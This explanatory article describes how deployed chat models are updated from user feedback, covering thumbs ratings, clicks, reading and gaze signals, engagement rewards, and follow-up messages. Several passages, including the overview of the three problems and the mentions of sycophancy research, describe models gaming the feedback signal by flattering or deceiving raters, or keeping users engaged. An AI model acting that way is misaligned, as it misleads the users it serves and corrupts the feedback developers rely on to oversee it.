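# Updating deployed chat models from user feedback: shifting data, gamed signals and limits on keeping logs

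## What user feedback is and how a chat model is updated from it

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, is a large language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) trained to answer messages in conversation. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for each answer it generates. They have long based those scores on comparisons made by paid workers. Once a model is in public use, developers can also use user feedback, which is the evidence users provide when they press thumbs-up and heart buttons, copy text, accept or delete suggestions, complain in their next message, or leave.

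### One conversation through the loop

Suppose someone asks a chat model to shorten a cover letter. The model's reply appears above thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The person copies the text into another window and presses thumbs-up. The company logs the conversation, the reply, the model version and the reaction. Software later turns the log entry into a training example consisting of the conversation so far, the reply, and a label of 1 for good or 0 for bad. Training on many such examples changes the model's internal numbers so that replies like the well-rated ones become more likely. The company then tests and releases the new version, and the next users react to its replies.

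OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to score each reply, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. OpenAI then puts the candidate through offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), safety evaluations and hands-on sessions with in-house experts. After that, it runs a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users or prompts to two versions of the product, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

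User reactions can therefore be used twice, to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. A test that relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is poorly suited to catching a fault caused by training on such ratings.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction that an analyst infers from behaviour not meant as a rating, such as reading time, a retry, a copied paragraph or a complaint in the next message. Researchers draw the line in different places. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the hearts that people leave on Meta AI's messages implicit, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists liking alongside copying and sharing as implicit feedback. A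 heart is a deliberate judgement, so it belongs with explicit feedback, although there is some logic in calling it implicit because it doesn't show what was good about the reply.

Users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant inside the company. The developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers have little reason to interrupt their work to rate a reply. By contrast, about 8% of turns contained a follow-up message with a recognisably positive or negative tone.

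Feedback rates vary widely between products. Meta AI's users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages. On BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot opened to the public for research, users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). The same paper reports that 31% of users gave feedback and 19% of conversations contained at least one thumb, so the rate also depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or people. Some of the variation comes from the interface. Leaving a heart on Meta AI requires a long press on the message, and some people never notice that they can rate messages. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 27 respondents said they had not submitted feedback because they did not know they could, which was 34.6% of the answers to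 that question.

Implicit feedback is more plentiful but harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that someone may read a useful reply, be satisfied and do nothing, so a missing rating or an uncopied answer is not a complaint.

### How users compare with paid annotators

The standard alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company pays annotators to compare replies under written guidelines. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback is free to the provider, could support continuous training, and could produce a model that adapts to individual people. User feedback also fits the provider's commercial interest in satisfied users who come back.

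Unlike annotators, users know what they wanted. An annotator can see that a cover letter reads well but can't tell whether it suits the applicant or the job. Han and colleagues argue more broadly that people who follow a company's guidelines may have different priorities from the public that uses the product.

The lack of guidelines also makes user feedback less reliable. A company can instruct annotators to check facts, or to prefer a polite refusal to a dangerous answer, but users have no such instructions. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Thumbs still track quality to some extent. When the BlenderBot researchers asked crowdworkers to judge the bot's messages independently, the crowdworkers gave a "good" rating more often to messages that users had liked than to other messages, and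 much less often to those that users had disliked. They sometimes disagreed with users, however, so a single thumb is weak evidence.

### From ratings to a changed model

Engineers describe a chat model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply in each context. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities towards replies with high scores. Since people could not score every reply that training generates, developers usually first train a separate reward model to predict how a person would rate a reply.

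Paid annotators read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. When the feedback is a reaction to a single reply, the reward model can instead estimate the chance that a reply will receive a thumbs-up or a heart.

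Training then searches for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the policy generates, and r is the reward model's score, so the first term is the average score. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one reply scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

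*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a policy's distance from the starting model. First, a reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from, so its scores can become unreliable if the policy moves too far. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. However, the penalty measures only distance, and a slightly more flattering tone may require only a small move, so the formula can permit that change if users reward it.

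### Single thumbs and the need for pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* also introduced a shortcut of the same name (DPO), which trains the chat model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula in reverse. Any policy can be treated as the best policy for some reward, and that implied reward equals β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing this term would require a sum over every possible reply, but it is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so subtracting one implied reward from the other cancels it. DPO puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

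Feedback from real use rarely has this form. The user sees one reply and rates it thumbs up or down, so nobody knows what they would have thought of an alternative. Asking users to choose between two replies does produce pairs, but a product can do this only occasionally without annoying them. A developer also cannot make pairs by matching a liked reply to one question with a disliked reply to another, because the prompt terms differ and do not cancel.

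*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each reply, the method computes the logarithm of how much more probable the current policy makes it than the starting model did, and compares this number with a reference point that estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. A good reply adds to the objective when its number is above the reference point, and a bad reply when its number is below. The reference point replaces the second reply that a pairwise comparison would use. If training raises the probability of good replies in a crude way that shifts the whole policy, the reference point rises too and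 cancels the gain.

The test closest to real thumbs feedback used OpenAssistant, a public dataset of rated conversations. The researchers kept one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data, and trained Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its answers won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's target answers, against 60.0% for a version trained with DPO on full pairs. The margins of error, nearly four points either way, overlap, so the result is better evidence that the method matches DPO than that it beats it. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples and still matched DPO, after giving each remaining good example about 13 times the weight of a bad one. This is useful because thumbs up and thumbs down are seldom equally common. The method also largely ignores examples that conflict strongly with the current policy. This protects it from mistaken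 clicks, but it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. These experiments used research datasets, so they don't show how well the method works with live users.

### How fresh the feedback is

Most companies retrain in batches, collecting user reactions for weeks or months before they train, test and release a new model. But the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, have retrained models within hours.

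How quickly a company trains on feedback affects how well the data fit the model. Conversations are on-policy data when they come from the same version of the model that the company is updating, and off-policy data otherwise. If a company updates its model in June and then trains it on thumbs ratings from March, those ratings cover replies that the June version may no longer give and none of its new mistakes. A reward model trained on the March ratings is only a partial fix, because it can score fresh replies from the June version but its scores are still based on the March feedback.

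Williams and colleagues describe two ways to obtain on-policy data. A company can deploy the model, collect reactions, retrain and repeat, or simulate users with another language model. They also adapt KTO to such a cycle, where each round uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the latest version. Faster cycles give fresher data but leave less time for the expert sessions and A/B tests that come before a release.

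### Who chooses to rate

Even fresh feedback comes from a minority of users who are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people use a chat model and 900 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company receives 18 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so 64% of ratings are positive even though 90% of users are satisfied. Now suppose an update makes the model chattier, and satisfied users become twice as likely to click. The company then receives 36 thumbs-up out of 46 ratings, or 78%, even though users are no more satisfied than before. An A/B test would show the same false improvement, because random assignment balances which users see each version but doesn't control which of them click.

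Users' willingness to react also depends on the kind of conversation. For example, Wang and colleagues write that people copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as a failure will undervalue good conversation.

The same difficulty appears in real data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's model Claude submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. A growing share showed a potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the model, how much people trusted it, or a change in who was sending feedback.

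Updating models this way raises three problems. Each update changes the replies people see and how they react to them, so the next update uses different data. Models can game the signal by flattering or deceiving the people who rate them, and users can game it by submitting misleading ratings. Law, contracts and users' choices limit which conversations a company may keep and for how long.

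## Clicks, reading time and session length as evidence of preference

Search engines had to learn from user behaviour long before chat models did. People rarely rate search results but often click on them, so researchers tried to measure how reliably a click shows that a result is good.

### What a click shows in web search

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, reported two eye-tracking studies, extending work they had published in 2005. Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is, while a camera recorded where on the results page they looked. The first study produced usable eye data for 29 students and the second for 16. In the second study, software between the students' browsers and Google secretly altered some of the pages. One group saw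 the normal results, one saw the top two swapped, and one saw the whole list reversed. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

In the first study, students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first. The swapped pages showed that this was only partly because students recognised the better result, which Google usually puts first. When the judges thought the first result was better, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the judges thought the second was better, students still clicked on the first alone 10 times and on the second alone only 7 times. This effect of a result's position on its chance of being clicked is called position bias. It arises partly because people don't look far down the page and partly because they trust the search engine to put the best result first.

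Clicks also depend on the other results on the page. Students who saw the reversed list clicked lower down, at position 4.0 on average rather than 2.7, but they also chose results that the judges had ranked lower. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than the alternatives the person noticed, but it is weak evidence that the result was good.

Joachims and colleagues inferred preferences from clicks on search results. If someone clicked on the third result but not the second, they had probably seen the second and passed over it, so the third counted as better. These inferences matched human judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% rate at which two judges agreed with each other.

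### Correcting for position

Comparisons between clicked and skipped results only contradict the order on the page, so an algorithm trained on them tends to reverse the list. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) instead corrected the click data with inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose a search engine shows results A and B 1,000 times each. A appears in a position that people examine 80% of the time and gets 10 clicks, while B appears in a position that people examine 20% of the time and gets 5. A has twice as many clicks, but about 800 people saw it, compared with about 200 for B. B is the better result because it got 0.025 clicks per person who saw it, compared with 0.0125 for A.

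The same division makes it possible to judge a new ranking system from old clicks. A good system puts relevant results near the top, so the sum of their positions is small. For n logged searches, the method estimates that sum for a new system S as:

$$\hat{R}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{y\ \text{clicked}}\frac{\text{position of } y \text{ under } S}{p(\text{position where } y \text{ appeared})}$$

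Here y is a result that someone clicked in search i, and p is the probability that people examine the position where it appeared. If people examine a position one time in five, a relevant result there gets a click in only one search in five, but that click counts five times. On average the result counts once, wherever it appeared. Results without clicks drop out of the sum, so nobody has to decide whether an unclicked result was bad or unseen.

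People also click on bad results by mistake. With enough data, these clicks don't change which system comes out best, provided that people who examine a result click good ones more often than bad ones, and that both rates are the same at every position. The second condition can fail because people trust the top results. Joachims and colleagues suggest letting the click rates vary with position to account for this.

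Engineers can estimate p, the probability that a user examines a result at a given position, without an eye-tracker by swapping the top result with a lower one in a small random share of searches. Because the result is the same in both positions, the ratio of its two click rates gives the ratio of the two examination probabilities. On a live search engine for scientific articles, a week of such swaps put the lowest examination probability at about 12% of that for the top position. A ranking system then trained on three weeks of weighted clicks did significantly better with users than the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

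Weighting can also distort a small dataset. If people examine a position 2% of the time, one click there is counted fifty times, even if it was accidental. In simulations, training on raw clicks worked better than weighting when data were scarce. With more data, the raw method hardly improved, while the weighted one approached the quality of a system trained on complete human judgements. Setting a minimum value for p helped with small datasets, because overestimating p does less damage than underestimating it.

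### The same correction in chat

A chat reply usually has no position in a list, so the closest equivalent to p is the probability that a satisfied user does something visible, such as copying the text. This probability differs between factual questions and open conversation. Wang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can correct for the difference. They took three datasets of rated replies, simulated users who copied only some of the replies they liked, and measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain. On one dataset, the model trained with plain inverse-probability weighting explained 6% of the variation, compared with 12% for the model with no correction. On the other two, weighting was only slightly better than no correction. The method needs clear negative examples in this setting, and it got them by treating uncopied replies as bad.

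One method estimates two numbers for every reply: the probability that the user likes it and the probability that a user who likes it will act. If the first number is 60%, in a factual exchange where 80% of satisfied users copy the answer, it falls to 23% when the user doesn't copy. In an open conversation, where only 10% of satisfied users copy, it falls only to 57%. The method explained between 31% and 79% of the variation, more than any rival method on all three datasets.

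However, the logs contain only the product of the two numbers, the share of users who like a reply and the share of those who copy it. A reply that half of users like and a fifth of those copy gets as many copies as one that a fifth like and half of those copy. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the model already distinguishes such cases. Search engineers are in a stronger position because they can measure p with a separate experiment.

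### Mouse movements and gaze

Chat replies contain few links to click, so Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for evidence of preference in how people read. They recruited 83 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 59 after discarding those who wrote weak summaries of their conversations. The dataset covers 1,336 questions, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

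Workers chose topics from a list of Wikipedia titles and asked a chat model at least three questions about each. For 641 questions they saw one reply, and for 695 they saw replies from two different models side by side. The models were DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Before asking the next question, workers had to score each reply from 1 to 5 and state a preference, either between the two replies or between the current reply and the previous one. The researchers tried to predict these stated preferences from the workers' behaviour.

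About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and used the worker's own webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. It stored no video. The researchers then calculated the time spent on each reply, the furthest character reached, the average position in the text at different stages of reading, and similar measures. They used almost the same measures for mouse and gaze, and added the lengths of the question and replies. From these features, they predicted which of two replies the worker preferred, using a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees.

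The researchers next tested whether better predictions make better chat models. They fine-tuned eight small open models with up to about 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on the collected replies. They then trained the models on the predicted preferences, using a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' replies to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the DPO training.

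| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions on 695 pairs | Average gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze features, no mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse features, no gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze features | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own stated preferences | not applicable | 0.11 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the text alone was almost useless. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, was right only 53% of the time when given just the text. All the replies came from competent models and the workers didn't know the topics well, so few obvious errors separated good replies from bad ones.

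The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the forest. With every feature left in, accuracy was 61%. The mouse and gaze forests differ by about 12 pairs out of 695, too few to rank the two signals with confidence. Accuracy also depended on the type of model. ModernBERT, the language model behind the text-only figure, reached only 59% when given the same behavioural features.

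Oddly, the forest that predicted preferences best did not produce the best chat models, and adding gaze to the mouse data cut the gain from training almost in half. The researchers suspect that the models learned noise from the webcam estimates, especially for long replies. Training on preferences predicted from mouse data also worked better than training on the workers' actual choices, even though the forest was trained only to predict those choices. This is partly because the workers gave no confidence ratings, so the researchers had to use ordinary DPO to train on the workers' choices. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the training method.

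A small test with human raters supports the general direction of these results. Mechanical Turk workers compared one model's replies to 30 questions before and after training, and rated the trained version higher overall in 37% of cases and lower in 15%. But they judged the version trained with both mouse and gaze data. The largest gain in the table came from a different version, which only an AI judge evaluated.

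Much of the signal in mouse movement seems to come from scrolling. The mouse and the eyes moved almost independently on short replies but together on longer ones, because readers had to keep the mouse over the text to scroll it. Placement also mattered, as it does in search. Workers read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one and paid most attention to the early part of the text.

The workers also knew that they would have to judge each reply, so they may have read more carefully than an ordinary user who just wants an answer. A company that adopted the method would need users to read each new batch of replies during training while it recorded their movements, because the forest can't score a reply until someone has read it. Gaze records may count as personal data.

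### Why reading time is ambiguous

Many of the strongest features in the forest measured time, and researchers have long disagreed about what reading time means. Joachims and colleagues (2007) describe two studies in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them. But Kelly and Belkin found in 2004 that reading time did not show which search results were relevant, because it varied too much between people and between tasks. Another study had more success by combining reading time with other behaviour, such as how people left the results page.

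A 250-word chat reply takes about a minute to read. Someone who spends a minute on a 50-word reply may be studying a useful formula, rereading a confusing sentence or answering the phone. Someone who asks for the date of an event may read the answer in two seconds and leave satisfied. Rewarding a model for reading time would teach it to write replies that are long or hard to follow. Dividing reading time by word count would remove the reward for length, but confusing replies would still be rewarded.

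When the same person reads two replies side by side, comparing them removes some of the variation between people and tasks. This may help explain why the features in the mouse and gaze study worked moderately well on pairs but accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores for single replies. Another reason, according to Chang and colleagues, is that workers rarely changed their scores within a session. The comparison also doesn't seem to have simply rewarded longer replies, since models trained on the mouse-based preferences wrote replies about 11% shorter than before.

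### Session length and return at Chai

A company can also measure how long the whole conversation lasted and whether the person came back. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried this on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

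The researchers turned logged conversations into labels in several ways. For example, one label marked a reply as good if the user went on talking, and another if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. They trained small reward models on these labels but left the chatbot unchanged. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and a reward model picked the one to show. This shifts what users see towards high-scoring replies, much as training the chatbot would.

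In the main test, new users spent thirty days with either the plain chatbot or one of three reward models. The table shows changes relative to the plain chatbot. User return is the share of people who used the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | User return |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
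| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model aimed at continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest rise in return. The one aimed at avoiding retries barely lengthened conversations, yet produced about twice the rise in return. Each return figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the last two is uncertain. Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that conversations up to 70% longer translated into a rise in return of more than 30%, but in this test the group with that rise had conversations only 16.8% longer. Chai ran the experiments on its own app, and the paper still has placeholders where some results should be.

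A retry may be the better signal because it concerns one reply, whereas a conversation can end for reasons unrelated to the last message. A test with star ratings also suggests that avoiding bad replies matters most. A reward model targeting replies worth at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 9%, while one targeting four-star replies had no measurable effect. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating carried little information.

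Session length also depends on more than reply quality. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Many conversations stopped at exactly 70 messages, the daily limit for users who didn't pay. A few ran to thousands of messages and made the average so unstable that the researchers excluded every conversation longer than 100 messages.

Even a real increase in session length is hard to interpret. People may stay because they are enjoying themselves, because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, or because every reply ends with a question. Someone who wants a shorter cover letter is best served by a session of one message. User return, which Meta's researchers later found correlated with heart reactions, is stronger evidence, since people tend to abandon an app that annoys them. But people also return out of habit or loneliness. Irvine and colleagues did not ask users whether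 they were glad they had spent the time, so the gains could mean that the chatbot was better company or just harder to stop using.

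## Learning from the messages users send next

A user who dislikes how a chat model shortened their cover letter can press thumbs-down or reply, "You cut my most recent job." The reply identifies the mistake and suggests how to fix it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the extra detail helps. They used a language model to insert errors into good answers to hard questions, many of them about programming and maths. They then asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to improve the damaged answers. It repaired 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when given a description of the problem and 81% when given instructions for fixing it. A thumbs-down conveys roughly as much as telling the model only that something is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model,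 repaired 86% with no feedback and 96% with full instructions, so it had less to gain from the detail.

### Finding feedback in public chat logs

Chat logs don't mark which messages are feedback, so researchers have to find them. Most use two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare language models. WildChat contains conversations that users of a free service shared in return for access to OpenAI's models.

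Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, began with the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that went beyond a single exchange. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of those (35%) contained feedback. The 101 examples fell into five categories:

| What the user did | Examples |
|---|---|
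| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the reply | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error only | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

The researchers then had Mixtral, an open language model, use these categories to find feedback. Only 43% of the passages it flagged matched their labels, and it missed over 40% of the examples they had found. Across the full collection it flagged about 174,000 passages, with about 15 negative examples for every positive one. The researchers point out that users benefit little from thanking a model, whereas correcting it helps them get a better answer.

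They also fine-tuned models on about 8,400 replies that had drawn praise. GPT-4 rated the trained version of Mistral-7B above the original in 78% of comparisons. But a version trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats was rated higher in 75%, so most of the gain came from training on conversations of any kind.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found feedback in about 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange. GPT-4's labels agreed moderately well with those of human annotators, scoring 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

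By contrast, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations by hand and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. Part of the gap arises because they included ordinary requests for refinement, such as asking for a label on a chart's axis. Estimates also depend on the detector, since GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled in full conversations.

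### Scoring the old reply again

Once researchers have found a complaint, they can label the earlier reply as bad or ask a model to write a better one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that keeps the original reply and uses the model itself to work out which parts of it the user's next message counts against. The method depends on the fact that chat models can often correct a mistake once they see the complaint.

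Suppose someone asks for an email to a colleague, the model writes one that opens with "Hey", and the person replies, "Make it more formal." The software gives the model the original request again, along with the reply and an instruction to use that reply as guidance. The model then calculates how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) in its original email would have been given the reply, without writing a new email.

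The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token being scored and y_{<i} is the part of the reply before it. If the probability of "Hey" falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the signal is log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39, and training makes that word less likely in similar contexts. If the probability of another word rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the signal is log(0.90/0.60) = +0.41, and training makes it more likely. A single complaint can therefore make some parts of a reply less likely and others more likely, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole reply.

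The method is a form of self-distillation. In distillation, engineers train one model to imitate another, called the teacher. Here the teacher is the same model, given the user's next message. After training, the model should write a formal email without the user having to complain first. If the replies come from the model itself, these token-by-token changes are equivalent on average to reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's ordinary probabilities and the teacher's. The method needs no reward model, paid annotators or stronger AI system.

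The method also doesn't need a separate detector to decide which messages are feedback. If the user follows the email request with "What is 27*4?", the probabilities barely change, so the signal is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for a small set of illustrative conversations. They also found that a change of topic sometimes produced a weak positive signal, as though moving on were mild evidence that the reply was acceptable.

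### Results on real conversations

The researchers started with about 20,000 conversations from the WildFeedback dataset. About 14,000 contained a follow-up, and these yielded around 50,000 interactions, each with the conversation so far, a reply and the user's next message. The researchers trained four small open models on this data. The table shows each model's scores before and after training.

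| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

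AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers, with a correction for length. AI judges also score the two Arena-Hard tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions. Scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, which don't depend on an AI judge's preferences, changed by −0.1 to +1.3 points.

Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but lost 13% of its score on hard prompts, which cover maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's next message, and that smaller models do this less well. The quality of the conversations also matters. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

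GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these logs, so the data are off-policy for all four models. The equivalence with reducing the divergence assumes that a model scores its own replies. A proper correction would require the probabilities that the original models gave to each token, which the logs don't contain. The researchers did not make this correction and acknowledge that this biases the training objective.

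When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its score on hard prompts fell to 3.1, so the models weren't simply copying GPT-4. Many of the replies came from a model weaker than Qwen3-4B, and users had often complained about them.

In other experiments the models did learn from reactions to their own replies, but language models played the users. One simulated user liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat those of the untrained version in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted again. However, one language model both played the user and judged the summaries, and it was instructed to ignore factual accuracy. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn a consistent style this way, but real users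 are less consistent and also care whether a summary is true.

### The link to users' hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the method to please users. They suppose that each user has an unobservable reward function that measures how much they value a reply. Under idealised assumptions, the method can be seen as maximising this function.

One assumption concerns the user. The probability of each next message must be proportional to how likely it is in that context, multiplied by the exponential of the reward it brings the user:

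$$p(o\mid x,y)\;\propto\;p(o\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)$$

The other concerns the model. When it sees the next message, it must revise the probability of each reply by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The training signal for a whole reply, averaged over the messages the user might send, then equals:

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities of all possible next messages add up to one. The researchers call the assumptions clearly idealised and note that language models don't literally apply Bayes' rule. People also don't choose every message by weighing its benefits.

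Even if both assumptions hold, Z depends on the reply as well as the prompt, whereas the extra term in DPO cancels because it depends only on the prompt. If one reply makes every possible next message one point more rewarding than another reply does, r and log Z both rise by one and the training signal doesn't change. The derivation gives some intuition for why the method might work, but it doesn't guarantee that training will make users more satisfied.

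### Evidence that follow-ups are a noisy signal

Liu and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion with a different method. They took prompts whose replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o mini write two new replies to each, one from the prompt alone and one from the prompt, the original reply and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one set of replies or the other.

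The table compares results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both tests.

| Model and source of prompts | MT-Bench, prompt only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, prompt only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
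| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below the 26.0 it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, whereas training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes.

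A complaint often adds a requirement that wasn't in the original request. For example, someone may ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is right for that person, but a model trained to give one in response to the first message will give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

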